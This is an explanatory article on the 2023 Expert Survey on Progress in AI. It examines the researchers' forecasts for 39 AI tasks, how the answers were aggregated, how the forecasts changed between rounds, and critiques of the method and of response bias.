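# When AI researchers expected 39 tasks to become feasible: the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

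## What were the researchers asked, and how were their answers combined?

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers between them estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Their combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

The estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the survey, and its researcher Katja Grace led all four rounds. AI Impacts (2024) describes its work as answering "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". In the organisation's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that the questions have stayed almost identical so that changes in the answers between rounds can be reported accurately. Much of the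 survey concerns larger matters, such as the risk of human extinction and the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The task questions are narrower, and their answers are easier to check afterwards.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, under the same title in October 2025. The preprint states that "all but four" of the tasks were expected to be feasible within ten years but lists six exceptions. The journal article has "all but six", which matches the list. A figure of 35 tasks rather than 33 therefore probably comes from the preprint.

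### Who answered

To find AI researchers, the organisers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

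AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own web page, describes a pilot that began on October 11 with two random groups of 1,003 people. The organisers offered payment to only one group. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50, or an equivalent such as a charitable donation, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The main invitations went out on October 15, and the survey closed on October 24.

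The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to limit participation bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If the email had mentioned extinction, for example, people with strong views on it might have been more likely to respond. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished.

To keep the questionnaire short, the software gave each person four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random. Each task received around 250 estimates; it would have been about 285 if all 2,778 people had given usable answers. The forecasts for laundry and mathematics therefore come mostly from different people, though both groups should resemble the whole sample because the assignment was random.

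### What "feasible" means

For the task forecasts, the survey told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the labs with the most money and computing power could do it within a year of deciding to, regardless of whether any lab would choose to.

This is a lower bar than people usually mean when they say AI "can do" something. A task can be feasible even if no business uses AI for it, and cost matters only if it is more than a very rich lab could afford. A laundry-folding robot would count even if only one prototype existed and it cost more than a clothing shop earns in a year. The survey's questions about HLMI and whole occupations are stricter about cost, since they require machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

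Under this definition, a task is already feasible if a lab could do it within a year of deciding to try, even if the lab never tries. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because labs may not have tried.

Each description then sets its own standard of success. Four of them, closely paraphrased:

- **Payment website.** Given a set of specifications, build from scratch a website that can process payments, including the part that users see, the part that runs on the server, and secure payment integration, without further human input.
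- **Fine-tuning a language model.** Given a one-sentence description of the task, download an existing open-source large language model and train it further, so that it improves on a benchmark measure chosen beforehand, without further human input.
- **Laundry.** Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".
- **Long-unsolved mathematics problem.** Given a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems that carried a prize of a million dollars each), solve one of them without further human input.

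These descriptions are much more exact than the short labels used for them in charts, though some require surprisingly little or leave details unspecified. The fine-tuning task requires an improvement but sets no minimum size for it. The mathematics task requires solving only one problem from a list, so the machine can pick the easiest. The laundry task specifies a human comparison and a speed, which rules out a robot that folds well at a tenth of a shop assistant's pace, but it does not say which garments must be folded. The payment site must handle payments securely, but the description gives no test for security.

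Other descriptions contain conditions that are easy to miss. For the board game Go, respondents forecast when a system could beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played, which requires efficient learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best players years before, but with far more training. According to the question, the champion Lee Sedol may have played 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo played something like a hundred million games against itself.

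Of the 39 tasks, 32 are unchanged from the 2022 survey. They include translation, speech transcription, computer games, poker, hit songs, a best-selling novel and a 5-kilometre race through city streets for two-legged robots. The organisers added seven in 2023: building the payment website, fine-tuning a model, solving the long-unsolved mathematics problem, finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, wiring a new house, replicating a machine learning study, and carrying out such a study and writing the paper. All seven are jobs to be done without human input after the opening instructions, while most of the older tasks describe a skill. Before adding questions, AI Impacts tested them in interviews where respondents thought aloud about what each question meant.

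The organisers also kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, which keeps the results comparable over time. Respondents who believed in October 2023 that a task was already feasible had no separate way to say so and had to express it through years and probabilities. The count of 33 may therefore include some of these judgments as well as forecasts.

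### Two ways of asking "when"

For every task the survey asked for three pairs, each made of a year and a probability. It collected them in two formats.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach given probabilities. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they estimate how many years will pass before the probability that the task is feasible reaches 10% (a "small chance"), 50% ("even") and 90% ("high"). Someone might write 1, 8 and 25 years.

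In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone might answer 60%, 85% and 99%.

Those two sets of answers express nearly the same belief, but the fixed-years framing produces systematically later forecasts. Grace and colleagues knew this from the earlier rounds. They randomly assigned half the respondents to each format and kept each person in one format throughout to avoid confusion. They gave the two halves equal weight when combining them because they did not know whether one framing was more accurate than the other.

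### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three points, but half named years and the other half named probabilities, so their answers could not be compared or averaged directly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) divides the processing into two steps, fitting a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregating the distributions, and notes that both require judgement.

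The survey team first cleaned the answers. If someone had written a calendar year instead of a number of years, they converted it, so 2033 became 10. They dropped answers in which the probability fell over time, since a task cannot be less likely to have become feasible by 2043 than by 2033. They also dropped incomplete answers and those without usable numbers. Across all the timing questions, including those on occupations and HLMI, the team removed about 1,350 of 17,793 answers under these rules.

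Next they turned each person's three points into a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for every future year, the probability that the task is feasible by then. They took the curves from the gamma family, in which the probability that the task is feasible within t years is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx / (Γ(k) θ^k)

The curve has two parameters. The shape k determines whether the probability climbs from the start or stays low for a while first, and the scale θ, in years, stretches the curve along the time axis. The constant Γ(k) makes the total probability equal 1. Every curve of this kind starts at zero today and rises towards certainty. For each respondent, the team looked for the k and θ whose curve best matched the three answers. With two parameters and three points, the match is usually close but seldom exact.

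Then they averaged. For n respondents, the aggregate forecast for a task in any given year is the plain mean of the individual curves at that year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The 50% year, which most summaries quote, is the year in which this average curve reaches one half. A task "has at least an even chance within ten years" when its 50% year is 2033 or earlier. The published charts also mark where the curve crosses 25% and 75%. That range reflects how unsure the respondents were, individually and as a group, and is not a margin of error for the survey.

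To see how the averaging works, suppose that only three people had answered about a task. Two got the fixed-years framing and put the chance within ten years at 80% and 10%. The third got the fixed-probabilities framing and answered 1, 8 and 25 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve with k near 1 and θ near 11 fits all three of these answers to within about two percentage points, and it gives a 60% chance within ten years. The average is (80 + 60 + 10) / 3 = 50%, so the task barely counts as expected within a decade, although one of the three respondents thinks it unlikely.

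An aggregate of 50% is therefore the average of the researchers' probabilities, not the share of researchers who expect the task by that date. In the example, two out of three expect it by then. If the three answers had been 45%, 45% and 60%, the average would still be 50%, but most of the respondents would think the task more likely than not to take longer.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" where they were supposed to give a number of years. The team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number that any other respondent gave. Such a large figure has little effect on the aggregate in a large group because the team averaged probabilities rather than years. A person who writes "never" for all three chances contributes a curve that stays near zero for any date of interest, which among 250 respondents can lower the aggregate by at most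 0.4 percentage points. If the team had averaged years, a single "never" would have pushed the mean date back by 400,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that the results were insensitive to the exact value chosen. In a small group, one such answer has a larger effect. Adding a fourth person who says "never" to the three in the example lowers the chance within ten years from 50% to 37.5%, which moves the task out of the group expected by 2033.

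## When did they expect each task, and how had expectations moved?

The researchers expected many of the 33 nearer tasks to become feasible well before 2033. In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues name three that had at least an even chance by 2028: building the payment website, producing a song that passes for a popular musician's new work, and fine-tuning a language model.

The full group is probably larger. The journal article by Grace and colleagues charts all 39 tasks, apparently in order from the earliest 50% year to the latest, since every task with a published date fits that order. Fine-tuning is 18th, so if the order holds throughout, the 17 tasks before it also had 50% years of 2028 or earlier.

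The chart shows each task's 50% year and 25% to 75% range without printing the numbers. Grace and colleagues describe the ranges as wide. They printed exact waits only for the six tasks expected last, so the table below gives years for those six and upper limits for the others.

| Task | Field | Place in the order | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short sorting program from examples | Software | 1 | 2028 or earlier |
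| Write a high-grade school history essay | Language | 2 | 2028 or earlier |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Games | 5 | 2028 or earlier |
| Imitate a known artist's new song | Creative work | 11 | 2028 or earlier |
| Build a payment website | Software | 14 | 2028 or earlier |
| Fine-tune a language model | Software | 18 | 2028 or earlier |
| Fold laundry | Robotics | 24 | 2033 or earlier |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | Creative work | 26 | 2033 or earlier |
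| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | Mathematics | 30 | 2033 or earlier |
| Find and patch a security flaw | Software | 33 | 2033 or earlier |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | Science | 34 | 2035 (12 years) |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | Research | 35 | 2035 (12 years) |
| Wire a new house | Robotics | 36 | 2040 (17 years) |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | Research | 37 | 2042 (19 years) |
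| Prove theorems fit for top journals | Mathematics | 38 | 2045 (22 years) |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Mathematics | 39 | 2050 (27 years) |

Researchers often expected tasks in the same field to become feasible at very different times. Among the 39 tasks, ordered by expected date, software tasks ranged from first to 33rd. Poker came fifth, while Go with a limited number of practice games came 32nd. Most robotics tasks came late, but researchers still expected robots to fold laundry, assemble LEGO sets and outrun the fastest people over 5 kilometres by 2033.

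Whether a task amounts to a whole job seems to matter more. Of the seven jobs that the organisers added in 2023, five are among the seven tasks expected latest. The researchers expected only three of the new tasks within ten years, compared with 30 of the 32 older ones. The count of 33 out of 39 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. A list of mainly whole jobs would probably have produced a much lower share.

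### The six later tasks

The two tasks with 12-year waits fall just outside the ten-year limit. One is to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey question's example, the system experiments with a ball in a game engine that follows Newton's mechanics exactly, then outputs the laws of motion. The other task is to replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference, to the standards of an established reproducibility challenge.

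The remaining four tasks were expected to take at least 17 years. No task falls between 12 and 17 years, so "all but four" would be correct for any cutoff in that range, which may explain the preprint's error.

The researchers expected AI to be able to replicate a machine learning study seven years before it could carry out a new one, from a one-sentence question to a paper that a leading conference could accept. In mathematics, they expected a gap of 12 years between solving problems with known solutions and producing new results. They thought AI would probably match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for young mathematicians, by 2033, but did not expect it to routinely come up with and prove publishable theorems until 2045.

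The long-unsolved problem comes last even though a system could pick the easiest one on the list. Its date is three years later than the 2047 forecast for HLMI, which is odd, because a machine that does every task better than human workers should be at least as good at mathematics. The two forecasts are not strictly contradictory. Human mathematicians seldom solve such problems either, so a machine could surpass them without solving one. Respondents also had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption when answering the HLMI question, but not the task questions. But probably few respondents had these distinctions in mind, and three years is a small difference for forecasts this uncertain.

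*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a later survey. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts on AI, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter only 30%; these are presumably the upper and lower quartiles. The 2023 aggregate did not reach 50% until 2050, so it must have been below 50% for 2040. The 2023 question was also easier to satisfy, because it allowed other famous problems and asked only whether a solution was feasible. A good part of the 2025 panel was therefore much more optimistic than the 2023 respondents were in aggregate.

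### From 2022 to 2023

The previous survey ran from June to August 2022 and had 738 respondents. Grace and colleagues report that between that survey and the 2023 one, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11. On average it moved 1.0 year earlier. Because the surveys were about fourteen months apart, the average wait from survey to 50% year shrank by about two years.

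Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.0 years for these shifts and a standard error of 0.18. The two figures do not fit together. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases:

2.0 / √32 ≈ 0.35

The printed 0.18 equals 1.0 / √32, so someone may have divided the average shift, rather than the standard deviation, by √32. With the corrected figure, the average shift is still nearly three standard errors from zero. That calculation treats the 32 tasks as independent, but they are not fully independent because each respondent answered questions about several.

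Expected dates moved by very different amounts from task to task. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the changes, the largest move towards an earlier date was for writing a bestselling novel. The next largest among the tasks was for translating a newly discovered language using a single document that exists in both languages. The dates for beating the best StarCraft 2 players, assembling LEGO and folding laundry moved later. Most tasks that involve writing or answering questions moved earlier, while several games and robotics tasks moved later. A plausible reason for the difference is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

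Grace and colleagues tested each task separately to see which shifts might be due to chance, using only answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. They used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after discarding the most extreme answers in each, so a few answers of "never" cannot distort the result. Seven of the 32 shifts passed the usual 5% threshold, all toward earlier dates.

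| Task | Average shift earlier (years) | Confidence interval (years) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | 0.004 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.007 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 | 0.012 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 0.026 |
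| Win a 5-kilometre race on two legs | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 | 0.036 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 | 0.037 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 | 0.040 |

With 32 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if nobody's views had changed. Seven is clearly more than that, but it is hard to say which of the seven shifts are real. The Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against chance findings, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0016. The smallest p-value, for the novel, is 0.0038, so none of the shifts is significant after the correction.

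The test may also overstate how much the expected dates changed. Respondents in this framing gave the number of years until they expected a task to be feasible, and the test probably compares those numbers directly. If it does, roughly 1.2 years of every shift in the table is just the time between the surveys, since someone who expected a task in 2030 in both surveys would have given a number about a year smaller in 2023. Only the confidence interval for the novel lies entirely above 1.2 years.

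The other 25 results do not rule out a change in opinion. For the publishable theorems, the interval runs from about seven years later to about seven years earlier, so expectations could have moved a lot in either direction. The evidence for an overall move towards earlier dates is therefore stronger than the evidence for a move on any single task, except possibly the novel.

### From 2016 to 2023

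Over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, however, the expected dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and earlier for the other 3.

This is surprising because AI had advanced a great deal in those seven years, and the researchers thought so too. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The forecast for HLMI had also moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, so one might expect the dates for narrow tasks to have moved earlier too.

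Some of the 15 later dates may result from the survey's design. Respondents can name only future dates, and every fitted curve starts from zero on the day of the survey. If the 2016 respondents expected a task by 2021, its 50% year in the 2023 survey has to be later, whether or not AI can already do the task. The organisers kept the old tasks on the list even if they thought AI had achieved them.

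The 2016 respondents may also have been too optimistic about the near future in particular. The HLMI answers fit this explanation, because the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the year with a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2027. But the limit on past dates also applies to the 10% year, which was only nine years away in 2016, so the HLMI answers cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

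In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that the 32 older questions also appeared in the 2016 survey, apart from minor edits, but in the journal article they refer to "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" without explaining why the other 14 are missing. They may have left out tasks whose wording had changed, though AI Impacts says few questions changed between 2016 and 2022, and 14 out of 32 would be a lot. They may instead have compared only a selection of tasks from the earlier paper.

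Most dates slipped after 2016 for the 18 tasks in the comparison, but this may not hold for the whole list. If the dates for all 14 missing tasks had moved earlier, the full count would be nearly even, with 17 earlier and 15 later.

### The 2019 and 2024 surveys

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led a separate one in 2019, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Her team contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part, according to Grace and colleagues. Zhang's team reported that forecasts for several near-term tasks were earlier than in 2016.

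The forecast date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved a lot from survey to survey. It started at 2049 in the 2016 survey, according to the abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues.

The forecast for a bestselling novel moved from 2049 in the 2016 survey to the late 2030s in 2022 and about 2030 in 2023. The two later dates are rough estimates. Grace and colleagues write that respondents expected the novel 20 years before either publishable theorems or the solution of a long-unsolved problem. Those two tasks have dates of 2045 and 2050, which puts the novel at 2025 or 2030. The later year is much more likely, because the novel is 26th in the order and a date of 2025 would put two-thirds of the list within two years of the survey. The 2022 estimate adds about nine years to the 2023 date, because AI Impacts reported a drop of that size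 in a post quoted by the news site DailyAI. If the novel was one of the 18, it must be among the minority of tasks whose dates moved earlier over the whole period.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 respondents, a little over half of the 2,778 it had in 2023. Its website wrongly calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists the higher 2023 figure. The results appear there under the title "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again. But the title refers to advanced AI in general, and between 2016 and 2023 the forecasts for HLMI and for many of the narrow tasks moved in opposite directions. The title alone is therefore weak evidence about how forecasts for any particular task changed.

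## How much do the forecasts depend on the method and on who answered?

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the tasks moved by one year on average. The question format can make a much bigger difference. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the organisers assigned the formats at random and each group had more than 800 people.

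### The format of the question

The gap between the two framings appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-years framing, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Grace and colleagues give the two sets of dates only for HLMI, but they have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could work out both sets for each task.

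The closest published case is an occupation, retail salesperson. Its combined date is later than those of the 33 tasks expected within ten years and earlier than those of the two tasks expected in 2035. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents expected it to reach a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. So the framing matters a lot even for something roughly a decade away, although the occupation question also required machines to be cheaper than people.

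By a rough calculation, using only one question format could change the count of 33. For HLMI, the combined wait was 24 years, the fixed-years wait was about 1.4 times that, and the fixed-probabilities wait was about 0.7 times. If the same ratios held for the tasks, the fixed-probabilities answers alone would cut the two 12-year waits to about eight and a half years and raise the count to 35. With the fixed-years answers alone, a task would need a combined wait of seven years or less to stay within the ten-year limit. At least 18 tasks would qualify, since their 50% years were apparently 2028 or earlier. The exact waits for the other 15 are unpublished, so the count would be somewhere between 18 and 33. The ratios for the tasks may differ from those for HLMI.

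The fixed-years framing also has a drawback for near dates. Its earliest date was ten years ahead, so the half of respondents who were given it were not asked about any year before 2033. If a 50% year for this half falls before then, it comes from the fitted curve.

Suppose someone gives a task an 80% chance of becoming feasible within 10 years, 96% within 20 and nearly 100% within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 4.3 years, in early 2028. But the same person might think the chance rises evenly over the first ten years, which would also match their answers and would reach 50% after 6.25 years, in early 2030.

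The 2028 dates for the payment website, the imitation song and the fine-tuned model therefore depend partly on the assumed shape of the curve. The count of 33 depends less on that assumption, because these respondents did consider a date ten years away.

Wording also affects the forecasts, at least for the broadest questions. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the year given a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The survey described each of the 39 tasks in only one way, so the effect of wording on those dates is unknown. It is probably smaller for folding laundry than for "every task", because respondents have less to interpret.

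### Fitting and averaging

Grace presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter, Joshua Blake, distrusted the assumed shape of the curves and asked for a test of how much it mattered. Adamczewski's reanalysis, published later that year, includes such a test.

Because a gamma curve seldom matches all three answers exactly, the survey team chose the one that minimised the squared error, which for a respondent's three probabilities p and the curve's values p̂ at the same dates is

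L = (p₁ − p̂₁)² + (p₂ − p̂₂)² + (p₃ − p̂₃)²

This formula gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight at every probability. Such a miss is minor near 50%, but moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance that the event doesn't happen from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve fits badly, it tends to match two answers well and miss the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

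But in the fixed-probabilities examples he shows, the neglected answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. Neglected answers are therefore less of a concern for the 50% years than for the 25% to 75% ranges in the charts.

Adamczewski then repeated the analysis using log loss, an error measure that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried other families of curves, including flexible ones of his own that pass through all three points. The aggregate forecasts hardly changed, and he calls the effect of the choice of curve "minimal". He says he does not fully understand why it is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

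The choice of average made a large difference. The survey team used the mean, while Adamczewski prefers the median. The two differ because opinions are spread widely and unevenly. For retail salespeople in 2043, for example, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. In every case he examined, the median was lower than the mean at early dates and higher at later ones. He has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and calls the mean a reasonable option.

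Adamczewski tested forecasts for HLMI, the automation of all occupations, and the automation of four single occupations, but not for any of the 39 tasks. The task forecasts probably behave similarly, since the questions have the same form and the survey team processed them in the same way. Switching between the mean and the median could then move tasks with dates near 2033 across the ten-year mark in either direction. In the earlier example of three respondents, the median chance within ten years is 60% and the mean is 50%.

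His finding about the curves is harder to apply to the tasks expected soonest. All six of his milestones come after the 33 tasks expected within ten years. The fixed-years answers closely constrain the curve around the 50% year for those milestones, but not for a task expected by 2028.

### Who answered

Only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took part. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 20% response rate for the 2019 survey, though only 296 of the 524 responses went into the forecasting analysis.

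To check for participation bias, Grace and colleagues collected public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment, with industry researchers 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and researchers in Asia responded at 84% of it. In the 2019 survey, respondents were also more often academics and had weaker publication records than non-respondents.

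The shortage of industry researchers among the respondents matters most for the task forecasts, because feasibility depends on what the richest labs could do, and people inside those labs know more about that than outsiders.

Even so, the effect on the averages is probably modest. If 30% of non-respondents work in industry, the industry share would be about 18% among respondents and 28% among everyone invited. If industry researchers also gave a task a chance 20 percentage points higher than academics did, their underrepresentation would lower the aggregate by about two points. That could change the count of 33 only for tasks already close to the threshold.

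Grace and colleagues checked whether these characteristics were associated with different views, but only for HLMI, and most were not. The main exception for dates was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Since people in Asia were less likely to respond, a fully representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

The 2022 survey invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, so Grace and colleagues tested whether adding four venues in 2023 had changed the task forecasts. For 30 of the 32 older tasks, the 50% years differed by less than 0.6 years. The difference was 1.3 years for telephone banking and 4.5 years for playing all Atari games.

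It is unclear which groups they compared. Their table's heading says old and new venues, but the text says the NeurIPS and ICML authors and the full sample. If the text is right, the gaps between those authors and the other respondents would be more than twice as large as the reported ones, because those authors make up 58% of the full sample. The gaps would still be under a year and a half for most tasks. The check supports the comparison between 2022 and 2023, but it includes only people who chose to respond, so it provides no information about what non-respondents thought.

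Comparing gender or employer also cannot show whether enthusiasts were more likely to reply than otherwise similar sceptics. In the October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to think this effect was small. The invitation was vague, and only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. On average, 96% of people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so those with a special interest in the subject were a small minority. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she does not call this a careful experiment.

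Most of these arguments address the criticism that people worried about AI were over-represented. They work less well against a milder bias that matters more for the task forecasts. People who find AI progress exciting may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about "the future of AI progress", whether or not they worry about it. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 to respond.

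In the comments on Grace's forum post, a reader called "lilly" doubted the results because so few people had responded. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that response rates differed between groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and that he would be surprised if people's views on risk made them even twice as likely to respond. He added that non-response distorts comparisons between questions or years less than it distorts the absolute figures. The reader answered that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and that at 15% nobody can rule out bias. Christiano's point about comparisons is a good reason to trust the order of the tasks more than their dates, because if optimists were over-represented, they would probably have brought most of the dates forward together.

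### Funding and the choice of questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to AI Impacts' financial links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to human survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

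Grace replies in the FAQ that money for such work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders. Grace also argues that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to do that and then introduce bias on purpose.

These objections mainly concern the questions about risk. The task questions do not mention harm or assume that HLMI will arrive, and Dietterich said he liked some of the survey's questions. A funder worried about rapid progress might welcome early dates, but the descriptions of tasks such as laundry or poker seem unlikely to have produced them. The organisers' interests may have influenced which tasks they added in 2023, such as carrying out machine learning research. If so, their choices lowered the share of tasks expected within ten years, since most of the new tasks had late dates.

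Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made two criticisms that do apply to the tasks. She noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that busy senior people ignore such survey invitations, as she had. Highly cited authors were less likely to respond, which fits her suspicion. However, Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI dates, so the lower response rate may not have changed the forecasts much.

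### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers could give wrong forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly, and that their own respondents disagreed so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth. They also count the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

They argue that the survey is still worth doing because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most individual guesses are not. Grace adds in the FAQ that policymakers cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on some view of the future. She recommends treating the survey's figures as rough estimates.

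Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person, not those that most respondents share. The gap between the two formats shows that shared errors exist, because at least one of the two groups, each with more than 800 members, must have been far off in its collective forecast for HLMI.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), researchers in science and technology studies at University College London, raise a more basic objection. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the 2023 survey wrongly treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking experts for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ. In summer 2024 they ran their own survey, which asked about attitudes and concerns instead, and analysed 4,260 responses.

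In the FAQ, Grace calls the methods of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues worse in most relevant ways and puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, because they count every questionnaire that someone started, while Grace's figure counts only the responses that were analysed, out of 99,516 invitations. Counting started questionnaires would put the 2023 survey's rate at about 18%, so its rate was higher on either measure. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

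A higher response rate does not answer their objection to forecasting, though, and they are partly right about the hidden disagreement. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues plotted a sample of individual forecasts, but for each task they show only a 50% year and a range taken from the average curve. Readers cannot tell whether a wide range means that everyone was unsure or that two confident groups disagreed. Showing the middle half of individual forecasts, as Adamczewski recommends, would help. The problem is the presentation, since the survey did collect three points from every respondent. An attitude survey gives no dates to compare with the task forecasts.

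Respondents must also have known more about some tasks than others. Many had probably fine-tuned models or tried to replicate a paper and could judge the obstacles, but few are likely to have wired a house or written a bestseller. The software assigned tasks at random, so a computer vision specialist was as likely to be asked about wiring a house as about fine-tuning a model.

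## Which tasks have been achieved, and what does that say about the forecasts?

More tasks may be feasible than have been demonstrated, because labs have little reason to attempt some of them. For example, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds would bring a lab no money and little prestige.

If the forecasts are good, about half of the tasks should become feasible before their 50% years, and a few should do so very early. One early task therefore does not show that its forecast was wrong, but it would count against the forecasts if many tasks became feasible early.

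A rough calculation gives the number to expect by now. If a task's 50% year is T years after the survey and its chance of becoming feasible is the same every year, the probability that it is feasible within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

December 2026 is about 3.2 years after the survey. By then, a task with a five-year wait has a 36% chance of being feasible. The chance is 20% for a ten-year wait and 8% for the long-unsolved mathematics problem, which has a 27-year wait. Adding the probabilities for all 39 tasks gives an expected total of between 10 and 14 feasible tasks. The real forecast curves have other shapes, and one advance can make several tasks feasible at once, so the true number could be quite different even if the forecasts were sound.

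### Scores for the 2016 and 2022 forecasts

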